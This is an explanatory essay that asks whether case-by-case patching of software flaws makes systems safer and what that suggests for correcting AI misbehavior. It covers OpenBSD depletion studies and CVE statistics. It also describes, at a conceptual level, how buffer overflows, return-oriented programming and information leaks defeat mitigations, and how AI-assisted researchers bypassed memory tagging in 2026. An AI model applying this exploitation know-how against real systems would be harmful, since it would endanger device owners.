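# What Decades of Patching Software Show About Incremental Defense, and What Follows for AI Misbehavior

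## How software is attacked and repaired

Software security is the work of keeping a program from doing things its owner does not allow, even when an attacker is trying to make it do them. Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider read private files, steal passwords or take over the machine. Since the 1970s defenders have mostly found and fixed these one at a time. A smaller group of engineers has argued for just as long that this will never produce a secure system, and has tried to build software in which whole kinds of flaw cannot occur. The dispute matters for AI because its developers also tend to correct misbehavior case by case.

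### One flaw, from mistake to repair

Suppose a company sells a photo viewer that shows a caption under each picture. Its programmer, working in the language C, sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption. The program copies text from the picture file into that memory until it reaches a zero byte, which marks the end of a piece of text in C. It doesn't check the length, because the programmer has never seen a caption longer than 64 characters and doesn't consider that one might be.

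A few years later, someone opens a picture with a 200-byte caption, and the viewer crashes. The caption is too long for the space reserved for it (the "buffer"), so the extra text overwrites the memory next to it. That memory includes the return address, which is where the processor should go once the copying finishes. The processor jumps to the overwritten address, finds no valid code there and stops.

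An attacker can write a caption that contains machine instructions and overwrites the return address with the location of those instructions. Anyone who opens the picture then runs the attacker's program. The doctored picture is an exploit, a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. The mistake it exploits is a buffer overflow. Buffer overflows are a bug class, a group of vulnerabilities with the same underlying error. They are also failures of memory safety, the property that a program accesses only memory it is allowed to access, and C does not guarantee this property.

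What happens next depends on who finds the flaw. If an attacker finds it and keeps quiet, it is a zero-day, a vulnerability with no patch because the maintainers don't know of it or haven't fixed it yet. A friendly researcher would normally report it to the company. Both may also find it independently, which is called rediscovery. The rate of rediscovery matters a lot because a patch only hinders an attacker if it fixes a flaw the attacker already knew about or would have found later.

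Once the company knows about the vulnerability, it writes a patch, a change that removes this one vulnerability. In this example, the patch is a single line that stops the copying at 64 bytes. The vulnerability also receives a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. The company then releases the update. On every machine that hasn't installed it, the vulnerability remains as an n-day, a vulnerability that is public but still present.

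Publishing a fix also helps attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of the viewer and find the flaw from the added length check. Google researchers suspect that attackers now use AI for this comparison (Greig, 2026, *Google*, The Record). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keeps the details of fixed bugs private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and users installing it. Organizations take 243 days on average to patch (Healey, 2026, *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*).

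### Patching, mitigation and construction

The patch makes the caption code safe, but the company can do more. The same programmer probably wrote similar loops for the file name and the camera model, and the patch doesn't fix those. A class of bugs can persist through a huge number of patches. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's code run in other visitors' browsers, is decades old and easy to avoid, yet it accounted for over 8,000 CVEs in 2025, according to the news site The Stack.

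A mitigation leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit or limits the damage. Multics, an operating system that dates from 1965 and was designed with security as a primary goal, had some good early examples. Karger and Schell, who broke into Multics for the US Air Force in the early 1970s, describe them in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). The hardware would not execute data as if it were instructions. The stack, the region of memory that holds return addresses, grew in the opposite direction from the usual one, so an overflow ran into unused space. The photo viewer's caption would still overflow on such a machine, but the attacker would find the overflow much harder to exploit.

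Security by construction means changing the language or the design so that a class of bug cannot occur, whatever mistakes the programmer makes. Multics also went some way in this direction. Its developers wrote it in PL/I, where every string has a maximum length and the compiled code cuts off anything longer. Karger and Schell wrote that a PL/I programmer "would have to work very hard to program a buffer overflow error", whereas a C programmer has to work hard to avoid one. They found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. They added that overflows were still possible, only much less likely, so Multics does not fully meet the definition.

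Even that strict standard covers only one class of bug at a time. Multics checked whether a user was allowed to make a request before carrying it out, but the user could change the request in between. This flaw, which has nothing to do with buffers, came from a shortcut to make the system faster, as Schell (1979) recounts in *Computer Security*.

Patches and mitigations together make up incremental defense, which builds security through many separate repairs and barriers rather than through a redesign that rules flaws out.

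### The complaint against "penetrate and patch"

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and no computer on the market could reliably keep a malicious user away from the secret files. The usual way to check was to send in a "tiger team", a group of friendly attackers, and repair whatever they found. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, gave the verdict of an expert panel on this practice. If the team finds flaws and the manufacturer fixes them, there is no assurance that the team found them all. If the team finds nothing, then "the security state of the system is unknown". Testers can prove that flaws exist, and they can never prove that none remain. (The second case was hypothetical at the time. No known tiger team had ever failed.)

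Roger Schell, the Air Force officer who had managed that study, took part in some of these break-ins and later described how the repairs went. An intelligence organization spent substantial effort fixing GCOS, which the Pentagon also used. The tiger team easily got around the fixes and could then reach classified files on other computers in the same network. Honeywell, the maker of Multics, corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, but the team broke in again through a hole that the corrections had created. Schell called this process a "treadmill", in which the designer has to find every hole while the enemy needs only one. He also observed that new attackers tend to find new holes even after earlier teams have found all they can.

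A flaw can be hard to find even for people who know it exists. The team planted a trap door in the master copy of Multics by adding fewer than ten instructions to about 100,000. It let anyone with the right password bypass the security checks, and Honeywell then shipped it to customers. According to Schell, the company could not find the trap door even after learning that it existed and how it worked. Karger and Schell add that an intensive audit at General Motors found it about a year after they had published a hint, because it returned an odd error.

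Anderson's panel wanted to replace all this with a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for people to analyze completely. GCOS, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large. The Air Force funded work on such a "security kernel" until it ended the program in August 1976, and nobody ever rebuilt Multics around one. By 2002, Karger and Schell thought security had become worse, because vendors were adding barriers to systems weaker than the Multics of thirty years before.

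The logical part of Schell's complaint is hard to fault. A test samples a tiny fraction of what an attacker might try, so failed break-ins can't prove that a system is secure. But it doesn't follow that patching adds little security for the effort, as Schell also claimed. A program with ten flaws left may well be harder to break into than one with a thousand, even if nobody can certify either of them. His evidence came from systems so weak that the team needed only hours or days to break in, and it reveals little about a system after twenty years of repairs. Researchers later used the operating system OpenBSD to measure whether fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. Schell also had a cancelled program to defend, which he estimated was about $10 million short of a full prototype. Karger and Schell concede in a footnote that penetration testing can find vulnerabilities worth repairing.

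Whether a defense is good enough depends on what the defender needs. The Air Force wanted a guarantee that would hold against the KGB, while the photo company would be satisfied if attackers found it too much trouble to break in and went elsewhere.

### Three yardsticks

That difference is one reason people who look at the same history disagree about whether patching works. Some may be counting the flaws that remain, while others measure what an attack costs the attacker or how much harm attackers do.

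These measures do not always improve together. Suppose the photo viewer has 50 overflows and the company fixes 40. The number remaining drops by 80%, but an attacker who needs only one may pay about the same for an exploit as before. If the company instead makes the caption's memory non-executable, all 50 flaws remain, but the price of an exploit goes up. If the viewer also becomes ten times as popular, harm may rise even while both of the other measures improve.

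Healey cites an estimate that a series of worms, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, caused over $250 billion in losses (in 2025 dollars) between 1999 and 2004. They spread so well because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. Under pressure from customers and governments, Microsoft took 8,500 employees off new Windows features and spent two months retraining staff to design secure software. Healey credits this with making the internet less vulnerable. But harm continued, while criminals and intelligence agencies became more professional and relied more on deceiving people.

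An attacker's costs can also fall even when the software doesn't change. Healey reports that in 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos Preview produced eight distinct exploits from already public vulnerabilities within a few hours, for well under $20,000.

Of the three, the number of flaws remaining is the hardest to measure, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. People count discovered ones instead, but that number can easily move in the opposite direction from the number remaining.

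### What the CVE totals measure

The usual figure is the number of new CVEs per year. The monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) add up to these totals:

| Year | CVEs published |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 |
| 2021 | 19,862 |
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2023 | 28,312 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 |

Other people's totals differ a little. The Stack gave 48,185 for 2025, for instance.

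A CVE records that somebody found and reported a flaw, which may have been there for years, so the increase in 2026 does not show that software became more than twice as dangerous. The biggest change that year was the amount of searching. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to searches with AI (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, raised its forecast for the year from 59,427 to nearly 70,000 CVEs, which was still far too low. Its researchers saw no broad decline in software quality behind the rise (SecurityBrief, 2026). A dip in the count would be no better a measure of danger, because it often means that people went on vacation or got sick (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026).

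Reporting rules also affect CVE totals. Linux kernel developers gained the right to issue CVEs in February 2024 and now issue them for thousands of ordinary fixes, on the grounds that "any bug could be a security bug". Mozilla used to group the memory safety flaws it found internally under a single CVE, but in 2026 it began to publish a separate advisory for each. In *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, Jericho (2026), writing from the perspective of the rival database VulnDB, estimates that at least 4,000 of the 2025 CVEs were not distinct vulnerabilities. Some researchers "farm" CVEs by collecting several for the same flaw. The totals also leave out many vulnerabilities, since VulnDB lists over 116,000 that have no CVE.

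The numbers in CVE identifiers also don't show how many vulnerabilities have been recorded. NIST's *CNAs and CVE Counting* explains that the bodies that assign CVEs receive numbers in blocks and hold them in reserve. *I do not think it means what you think it means* (Jericho, 2016) reports that when CVE-2016-10001 appeared in December 2016, only 5,333 identifiers in that year's list were live.

Counts of flaws that attackers have actually used are a closer measure of harm, and they have also risen. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two thirds higher. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of exploited flaws by 27 November, against 224 in 2025. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck puts the exploited share of all CVEs at a stable 1.4% or so, which would mean that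 the number of exploited flaws is growing about as fast as the total. The rise in CVEs therefore reflects more than changes in record-keeping, but the lists differ on how much worse things have become. They also count a flaw that hit one company the same as one that hit ten thousand.

AI developers mostly fix misbehavior one behavior at a time, training a model not to repeat each thing it does wrong. Should they expect each repair to leave less to go wrong, or will new failures keep turning up as fast as they can fix the old ones?

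## OpenBSD: does fixing flaws use them up?

Fixing flaws leaves a program with noticeably fewer of them only if it has few enough for people to fix a good share. Researchers call this decline depletion. They look for it indirectly, by checking whether people find flaws in the same code less often over time. Much of the evidence comes from OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long prioritized security.

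### Rescorla's doubt

The dispute goes back to Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*. Suppose a friendly researcher finds a flaw. If she reports it, the patch alerts attackers, who break into machines that don't have it yet. Call the cost of those public attacks P. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case a small circle exploits it secretly, at a cost S, until the secret gets out and the public attacks follow anyway. If r is the probability of rediscovery, reporting reduces the expected harm only when

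r × (S + P) > P

If the secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as the public ones, r has to be above 80%. (Automatic updates would lower P and make reporting look better, as Rescorla acknowledged.)

The value of r depends on how many flaws there are, because two people are much more likely to find the same flaw in a program with ten than in one with a million. So Rescorla looked for depletion in ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. For four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), he counted the flaws reported in each quarter after release. He tried to fit a falling straight line and a decaying exponential, and found no significant trend in any of the four. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and reports clearly declined only for the 1999 group. Pooling all 1,391 flaws in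 his data did produce a downward curve. Even with this method, which he knew exaggerated the decline, half the flaws took about 2.5 years to surface.

Rescorla concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that searching for flaws was hardly improving the software. Even if flaws were slowly running out, he argued, the search might not be worthwhile, because people would rather suffer an attack later than now. If society discounts future harm by 3% a year, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when an attacker's discovery of it would do at least 12% more damage than a well-meaning researcher's.

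Rescorla's failure to detect a decline doesn't show that there wasn't one. He had only 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat, so he could easily have missed a moderate decline. ICAT was also a poor source for the age of a flaw, because people who reported flaws often tested only recent versions of the program.

Thor Lancelot Simon also challenged Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is very rare. On a mailing list in June 2004, he objected that other people tended to find the same bugs he did, and Rescorla replied that the question was still open. Ozment (2007), in *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security*, later checked Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and wrote to the people they credited. At least 14 of the 182 flaws with a named finder, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders. That counts only rediscoveries before Microsoft released its patch, which usually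 took a few months, so the rate over the whole life of a flaw is presumably higher, though it would have to be much higher to reach 80%.

### Sparse or dense?

In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are "dense or sparse". Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, explained that the answer matters because removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from six thousand makes no detectable difference and the effort might be better spent elsewhere.

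*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, a 2023 paper, answers Schneier's question by arguing that modern deployed software always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. That may well be true, but it doesn't distinguish a program with one flaw left from a program with ten thousand. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) more usefully suggests that flaws may be sparse in a heavily searched program, such as the browser Chrome, while the world has so much code, changing so fast, that the supply of flaws never runs low. If so, researchers have to answer the question one program at a time, preferably for code that stays the same while they count.

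### The old code in OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, did this for OpenBSD. They chose it because it was a favorable case. If the rate of discovery wasn't falling even there, it presumably wasn't falling in systems whose developers cared less about security. (They say Rescorla found a decline in Red Hat but not in the other three systems, although his own paper treats none of the four results as reliable.)

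They started from version 2.3, released in May 1998, and followed fifteen releases over 7.5 years. They merged OpenBSD's own list of security problems with four public databases, then read through old versions of the source code by hand to work out when each flaw had first appeared, information Rescorla didn't have. They counted closely related flaws as one if someone reported them within a few days of each other.

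Of the 140 vulnerabilities in the study, 87, or 62%, were already in the code when the study began. At least 61% of the lines in the final release had not changed since 1998, so the old code's share of the flaws was roughly proportional to its size. The security of the whole system therefore depended heavily on the flaws that remained in the old code.

The old flaws also took a long time to find. Half of the 87 were still undiscovered 2.6 years after the study began, and the true median is at least that long, because this figure leaves out any flaws that nobody had found by 2005.

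But discoveries did slow down. People reported 58 old flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, one short of the study's total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The 95% confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, don't overlap. Ozment and Schechter also ran the Laplace test, which checks whether the gaps between events are getting longer or shorter, and found a significant decline by the end of the sixth year.

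The number of old flaws found could also have fallen because people stopped looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that they had no measure of how many people were searching, how skilled they were or how long they spent. Their counts by release allow a rough check. While the first seven releases were current, people found 55 old flaws and 18 newer ones. While the last seven were current, they found 29 old flaws and 31 newer ones. The total fell only from 73 to 60, so flaw hunters had clearly not abandoned OpenBSD. But they may have shifted their attention to the newer code, especially since it included encryption software that was likely to interest them. The counts can't distinguish such a shift from depletion of the old flaws.

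### A curve that never reaches zero

How much of the old supply had people used up by 2005? Ozment and Schechter tried seven models that engineers use to predict how often a system will fail as they repair its faults. Only one, Musa's logarithmic model, fitted acceptably. It has two parameters. If a is the rate of discovery at the start and b measures how quickly it declines, then after t days

rate = a / (1 + abt)

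expected finds so far = ln(1 + abt) / b

Over about 2,738 days, the fitted rate fell from 0.051 flaws found a day, or one every 20 days, to 0.024, or one every 42 days. At the end of the study, 1 + abt therefore equals 0.051 / 0.024, or about 2.13, which makes b about 0.0081. The expected number of flaws found is then ln(2.13) / 0.0081, or about 93. The actual number was 87, so the curve fits the data reasonably well.

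The parameter b means that each flaw found lowers the rate of further finds by about 0.8%. A single patch therefore barely changes that rate, but 87 together cut it roughly in half.

Extending the same curve gives a sense of what slow depletion would look like:

| Years since May 1998 | Days between finds | Expected finds in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 42 | 93 |
| 15 | 64 | 146 |
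| 28 | 102 | 204 |

Another 7.5 years of searching would turn up about 53 more old flaws, compared with 93 in the first 7.5 years. In 2026 people would still be finding three or four a year in code from 1998. These extrapolations go well beyond the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

The last column never levels off, because a logarithm grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The model therefore has no total number of flaws. One of the paper's headline results is that 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities had been found, but it's unclear what total that percentage refers to. The paper calls the figure a "purification level", where 1 would mean a program free of vulnerabilities, but doesn't show how to calculate it. It can't simply be the drop in the rate, which is 53%. If the 87 reported flaws were 67.6% of the total, the total would be about 129, but the model's curve passes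 129 after roughly twelve years and keeps rising. At best, then, the figure is a share of the flaws that people would find within some limited period, and it can't be used to work out how many are in the code.

Other models assume a finite total. The Goel-Okumoto model, which Rescorla used, gives the expected number of flaws found by time t as N(1 − e^(−bt)), where N is the total (Tian, 2005, *Software Reliability and Safety*). That number never exceeds N, however long the search goes on. Over seven years, a finite curve can look much like an unlimited one, even though only the finite curve implies a limited number of flaws left to find.

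Geer suggested estimating the number of flaws in OpenBSD the way biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch and remove frogs for a fixed time, then later do the same for an equal time. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, the original number is the first catch squared divided by the difference between the two catches. For OpenBSD that is 58² / (58 − 28), or about 112 flaws, of which about 26 would be left.

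This is a much more encouraging picture, but it depends on two unlikely assumptions, that people searched equally hard in both halves and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Geer (2019) also cites an estimate from the security firm Veracode of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. OpenBSD had 10.1 million lines in 1998, so at that density it would have started with about 1,000 vulnerabilities, and the 87 that people found would be less than a tenth of the total. OpenBSD probably had fewer vulnerabilities per line than the average program, since its developers had audited it extensively before the study began. Still, estimates of the share found range from under 10% to over 75%, depending on the assumptions.

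### Six more months of data

In his dissertation, a year after the paper with Schechter, Ozment reexamined the evidence using a revised data set that covered eight years. It contained 97 old flaws, 58 found in the first half of that period and 39 in the second. Musa's model no longer fitted the data, but two other models did. One predicted about 68 more finds over the next ten years, and the other about 52.

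He also found a problem with all of these models. They assume that each discovery is independent, but someone who finds one flaw often looks for more of the same type. His tests detected runs of related discoveries even after he merged the obviously related reports. He therefore called his own earlier use of the models "theoretically unsound" and concluded that the rate was declining but that the evidence was "not statistically significant".

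The earlier result was fragile, because a modest revision to the data triples the estimate of what remains. Redoing the frog calculation with 58 and 39 finds raises the estimated original number from 112 to 177, and the number left from 26 to 80.

Slow depletion is still the most natural reading, though it could easily be wrong about the speed. The second half produced a third fewer finds than the first, and none of the newer versions that Ozment checked had more finds in the second half of its record than in the first.

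### Twenty-two years, and Firefox

A longer record might show whether fixing flaws uses them up. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (2022), Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. For each one, they traced the lines of code changed by the patch back to the release where those lines first appeared. They then calculated how many of these flaws each release contained per million lines, separately for inherited and newly added code.

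In both programs, the density of flaws fell almost continuously in inherited code but fluctuated with no clear trend in new code. Shi and colleagues concluded that both programs were getting more secure, but that today's developers "do not necessarily produce more secure code".

The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it seems, because a release's count includes only the flaws that people had discovered by 2020. If a program had a million flaws, and people found and fixed ten a year from 2000 to 2020, the release from 2000 would have 200 known flaws, the one from 2010 would have 100, and the one from 2019 would have ten. The curve would fall steadily, although the program would still have nearly all its flaws. Shi and colleagues warn that the latest releases may contain undiscovered flaws, but the same problem affects the entire curve. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws in their data had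 survived for more than seven years.

A simpler measure from the same study, the number of flaws found per year, is more persuasive. Of the 263 OpenBSD flaws, 114 were found after the period Ozment and Schechter covered. That is about 20 a year before late 2005 and 8 a year afterwards, in old and new code together. Search effort is again unmeasured, and fewer people may have been searching OpenBSD in the 2010s. But the slowdown that Ozment could not quite establish at least didn't reverse.

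The finding about new code is stronger, because the bias runs the other way. Recent code has had less time to reveal its flaws and so should look better than it is, and even with this advantage it showed no clear improvement. If that pattern is general, a program gets safer where people leave it alone and patch it, while every new feature brings in fresh flaws at about the old rate. (The age of code later became one of the arguments for writing new parts of Android in a different language.)

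Firefox had nearly ten times as many known flaws per line as OpenBSD, though Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to Firefox, which is more widely used and attracts more attention from researchers and attackers. Half of Firefox's flaws were gone within 308 days, against 477 for OpenBSD, and they suggest that a larger developer community and more test releases may explain the difference. Short-lived flaws therefore don't show that a program has few of them, and may only mean that many people are looking.

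### A flaw from about 1999

In 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD. It must have entered the code around 1999, near the start of the period covered by Ozment and Schechter's study, and it survived two decades of audits by some of the most security-conscious developers. Neither that study nor the one by Shi and colleagues could have counted it.

Finding one old flaw doesn't prove that patching OpenBSD achieved nothing. Musa's curve describes a supply of flaws that is slowly running down, and it still predicts a few finds a year in code of that age. A supply that wasn't running down would also produce late finds, so one old flaw is compatible with both.

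A find in 2026 does count against the most optimistic estimate. If OpenBSD had started with 112 flaws and people had kept removing them at the pace of the frog calculation, the expected number left by 2026 would be about 0.5. If it had started with 177 and people had removed them at the slower pace in Ozment's revised data, about 11 would remain, and a find would not be very surprising.

All these calculations also assume that the searchers of 2026 are much like those of 1998, but an AI model isn't much like a human searcher. Some flaws are harder to find than others, and people find the easy ones first. The rate can then fall because human searchers have run out of flaws they can find, even though plenty remain for anyone with a better method. Ozment warned in 2007 that a new tool for detecting vulnerabilities could quickly make estimates like his obsolete.

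Empirical Security disagrees with the optimists in *The Knowing Machine*, arguing that AI models have now confirmed that vulnerabilities are dense by finding thousands of them in heavily audited software. But those thousands are spread over many programs, some with tens of millions of lines, so they would also fit Errata Security's view that flaws are sparse and code is plentiful. Interpreting the OpenBSD find requires knowing what else the search found and how much of the code it covered. The flaw would be good news for OpenBSD if it was the only one found in a thorough search of the whole system, and very bad news if it was picked from several hundred. An even better test would be to fix everything the model found, run it again with the same effort and see whether it finds fewer flaws. Mozilla's 2026 search of Firefox comes with counts, so it is a better place to look for an answer.

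## Memory corruption: making a common bug harder to exploit

An attacker still has to turn one of a program's remaining flaws into a working exploit. Since the late 1990s, engineers have added a series of barriers to make that step harder, mostly for failures of memory safety, also called memory corruption. These barriers have made phones and browsers much harder to attack, but they have also led attackers to chain more flaws together and to choose easier targets. In 2026, a small team working with AI got past even the newest of these barriers.

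### What an overflow overwrites

In the photo viewer, the 64 bytes for the caption sit on the stack, close to the return address. The copied text fills this part of memory from top to bottom:

```
+-----------------------------+
|  caption (64 bytes)         |
+-----------------------------+
|  other local data           |
+-----------------------------+
|  return address             |
+-----------------------------+
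|  data of the calling code   |
+-----------------------------+
```

A caption longer than 64 bytes overflows the top box and overwrites the boxes below, which lets an attacker point the return address at instructions hidden in the caption.

This attack works only if the program doesn't detect the change, the processor runs data as if it were code, and the attacker knows where in memory the caption is. Each of the three oldest barriers removes one of those conditions.

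### The cheap barriers

A stack canary is a random number that the program puts just before the return address when a function starts and checks before the function returns. An overflow from the caption has to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, so the program detects the change and stops. Attackers moved on to flaws that let them write to a chosen place without touching anything in between. They also targeted other stored addresses that canaries don't guard. *SoK* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of some thirty years of attacks and defenses, lists six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past the standard barriers. All six took control when the program called a function through a corrupted address, so stack canaries didn't stop them.

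Non-executable memory, which Multics already had, came to ordinary processors in the 2000s and made instructions hidden in a caption useless. Attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. In return-oriented programming, they string together short fragments of this code, each ending in a return instruction, to perform the operations they want. The standard C library, which nearly every C program loads, usually contains enough fragments to carry out any computation. Browsers also weaken this barrier because they translate the scripts on web pages into machine code while running, and so need some memory that they can both write to and execute.

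To reuse code, attackers have to know where it is. Address randomization puts the program's code and data in different places each time it starts. On older 32-bit machines, there were so few possible places that attackers could guess the right one. On 64-bit machines guessing is impractical, but a flaw that lets an attacker read memory makes it unnecessary. A library moves as one block, so one leaked address reveals where the rest of it is. Szekeres and colleagues call such information leaks the main weakness of randomization. Leaks used to be hard to exploit remotely, but browsers, PDF viewers and office programs run scripts that come with the document. A script can read the leaked address and finish building the attack on the victim's machine.

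### Limiting where the processor can go

Control-flow integrity, which Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, counters code reuse more directly. Before the processor jumps to an address read from memory, the program checks that the address is a legitimate destination. A related technique, the shadow stack, keeps a second copy of each return address elsewhere and compares the two.

Deciding which jumps are legitimate is difficult. A precise list of destinations for every jump requires an analysis of the whole program, including all its libraries, and vendors ship libraries separately. The original implementation therefore let any indirect call go to any function that the program ever calls indirectly. That rules out most code fragments but leaves attackers many whole functions to use. Attackers can also leave the jumps alone and change only data. If a variable records whether the user is an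 administrator, an attacker can gain administrator privileges by overwriting it, without causing an illegitimate jump.

Szekeres and colleagues collected the slowdowns that developers had measured for these and other techniques:

| Technique | Average slowdown | Worst case | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Randomization, except of the main program | 0% | 0% | Yes |
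| Full randomization on 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Complete memory safety, added to existing C code | 116% | 300% | No |

The measurements are only rough because they come from different machines and test programs. Szekeres and colleagues put the limit for wide adoption at a slowdown of about 10%, though some techniques below that limit also failed to gain wide adoption because they didn't work with existing libraries. The pattern is still clear enough. Vendors adopted the barriers that caused almost no slowdown, although researchers already knew ways around them. They didn't adopt the one that would have stopped memory corruption altogether, because it more than doubled the running time. Google later avoided most of that slowdown in Android by writing new code in a memory-safe language.

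Moving the checks into the processor also makes them faster. In 2018 Apple added pointer authentication to the iPhone's chip. The processor attaches a signature to a stored code address and checks the signature before using the address, so an attacker who changes the address also has to forge the signature or find a way around it.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage after an attacker has taken over part of a program. Firefox runs each website in a separate process with few privileges, so a flaw in the code that displays pages doesn't immediately expose the user's files. The main drawback is higher memory use, since every process needs some memory of its own.

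Attackers responded by exploiting a second flaw to escape the sandbox. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of attacks in 2025, examined the browser sandbox escapes that came to light that year. They all went through the operating system or hardware underneath, and none exploited a general weakness in the sandbox itself. Two used flaws in the software for phone graphics chips. Browser makers can't fix that software, and web pages can still reach it because people want fast graphics.

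### Memory tagging

The newest barrier comes closer to preventing the corruption itself. When a program requests memory, the system labels that piece of memory with a secret tag. Every later read or write there must carry the same tag, and the processor checks it. Neighboring pieces have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch and crashes the program. Tagging also catches use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The system changes the tag when it reuses the memory, so the old tag no longer works.

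Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for this in 2019, mainly as a way to find bugs. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) explains why Apple considered the specification too weak against attackers. In one mode, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, which an attacker could exploit. The processor also didn't check access to some kinds of memory, which had no tags. Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version and built it into the iPhone 17, where it protects the kernel (the core of the operating system) and more than 70 other processes. Researchers had also shown that attackers could learn the tags on Google's Pixel phones from the processor's timing, and Apple designed its chip to prevent that.

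Apple describes the slowdown as minimal but gives no figure. It does say it devoted more chip area, processor speed and memory to security than ever before. To limit the use of these resources, the system tags only small pieces of memory and protects the rest with a less demanding method, which keeps different types of data apart.

Apple's in-house attack team spent five years trying to defeat the design. It tried to rebuild real exploit chains that spyware companies had used against iPhones, six of which Apple shows in a chart, and failed with every one. Attackers can normally replace a patched memory flaw in a chain with another, but that didn't help here because tagging blocked so many of the steps in between. The team also tried the recent flaws it thought most likely to survive. Some did, such as an overflow that stays within a single block of memory, but Apple calls these extremely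 rare.

This is better evidence than most vendors offer, since the team tried to adapt the attacks rather than just replay them. But the team was Apple's own, and no team can anticipate every attack outsiders will think of. *The History of iOS Exploits* (Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, 2026) lists the barriers Apple added between 2011 and 2025 and the methods that got past them. In spring 2026, memory tagging was the only barrier with no bypass listed.

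In May, the security company Calif announced an exploit for the kernel of a Mac with memory tagging switched on. One of its researchers had found the two flaws it uses on April 25, and the exploit was working by May 1. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview helped with both steps, although Calif says that getting past memory tagging required human experts. The exploit alters data without changing which code the processor runs, a kind of attack that control-flow integrity also misses. It starts from an ordinary user account on the Mac, so an outsider would first need some other way in. Apple released fixes in macOS 26.6, according to Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), who built the exploit. Between March and July, they and their colleagues reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple.

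In October Calif went on to demonstrate an "untethered" jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro, one that removes Apple's restrictions and survives a restart. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) calls it the first for current Apple hardware since iOS 9, released in 2015. iTnews reported in *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* that it, too, bypassed memory tagging.

On November 3 the team showed an attack on an iPhone in Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at special risk that turns off many features. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) describes how the victim accepts a doctored PDF from a nearby device, and the attackers take over the phone. They keep control even after the owner installs iOS 27.2, which closes most of the holes behind the earlier jailbreak. It is unclear whether the attack works on a phone that already has the update. By default an iPhone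 accepts such files only from the owner's contacts, which greatly limits the attack's reach. In March Apple had said it knew of no successful spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. The November demonstration doesn't contradict that, since researchers carried it out. Stefan Esser of Calif nevertheless dismissed such statements as mostly marketing. In his view, Lockdown Mode can't prevent attacks and can at most turn off features, tighten protections or force attackers to get a click from the victim.

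### The arithmetic of layers

None of these barriers is reliable alone. The case for using them together is that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose an attack needs k separate flaws, and an attacker who spends a year looking has a probability p of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the probability of finding them all is

p × p × … × p = pᵏ

| Flaws needed (k) | Chance if p = 0.2 | Chance if p = 0.4 |
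|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.4% |

If an attacker has a probability p = 0.2 of getting past each barrier, three such mediocre barriers together stop an average of 124 out of 125 attackers. This result depends entirely on the barriers being independent.

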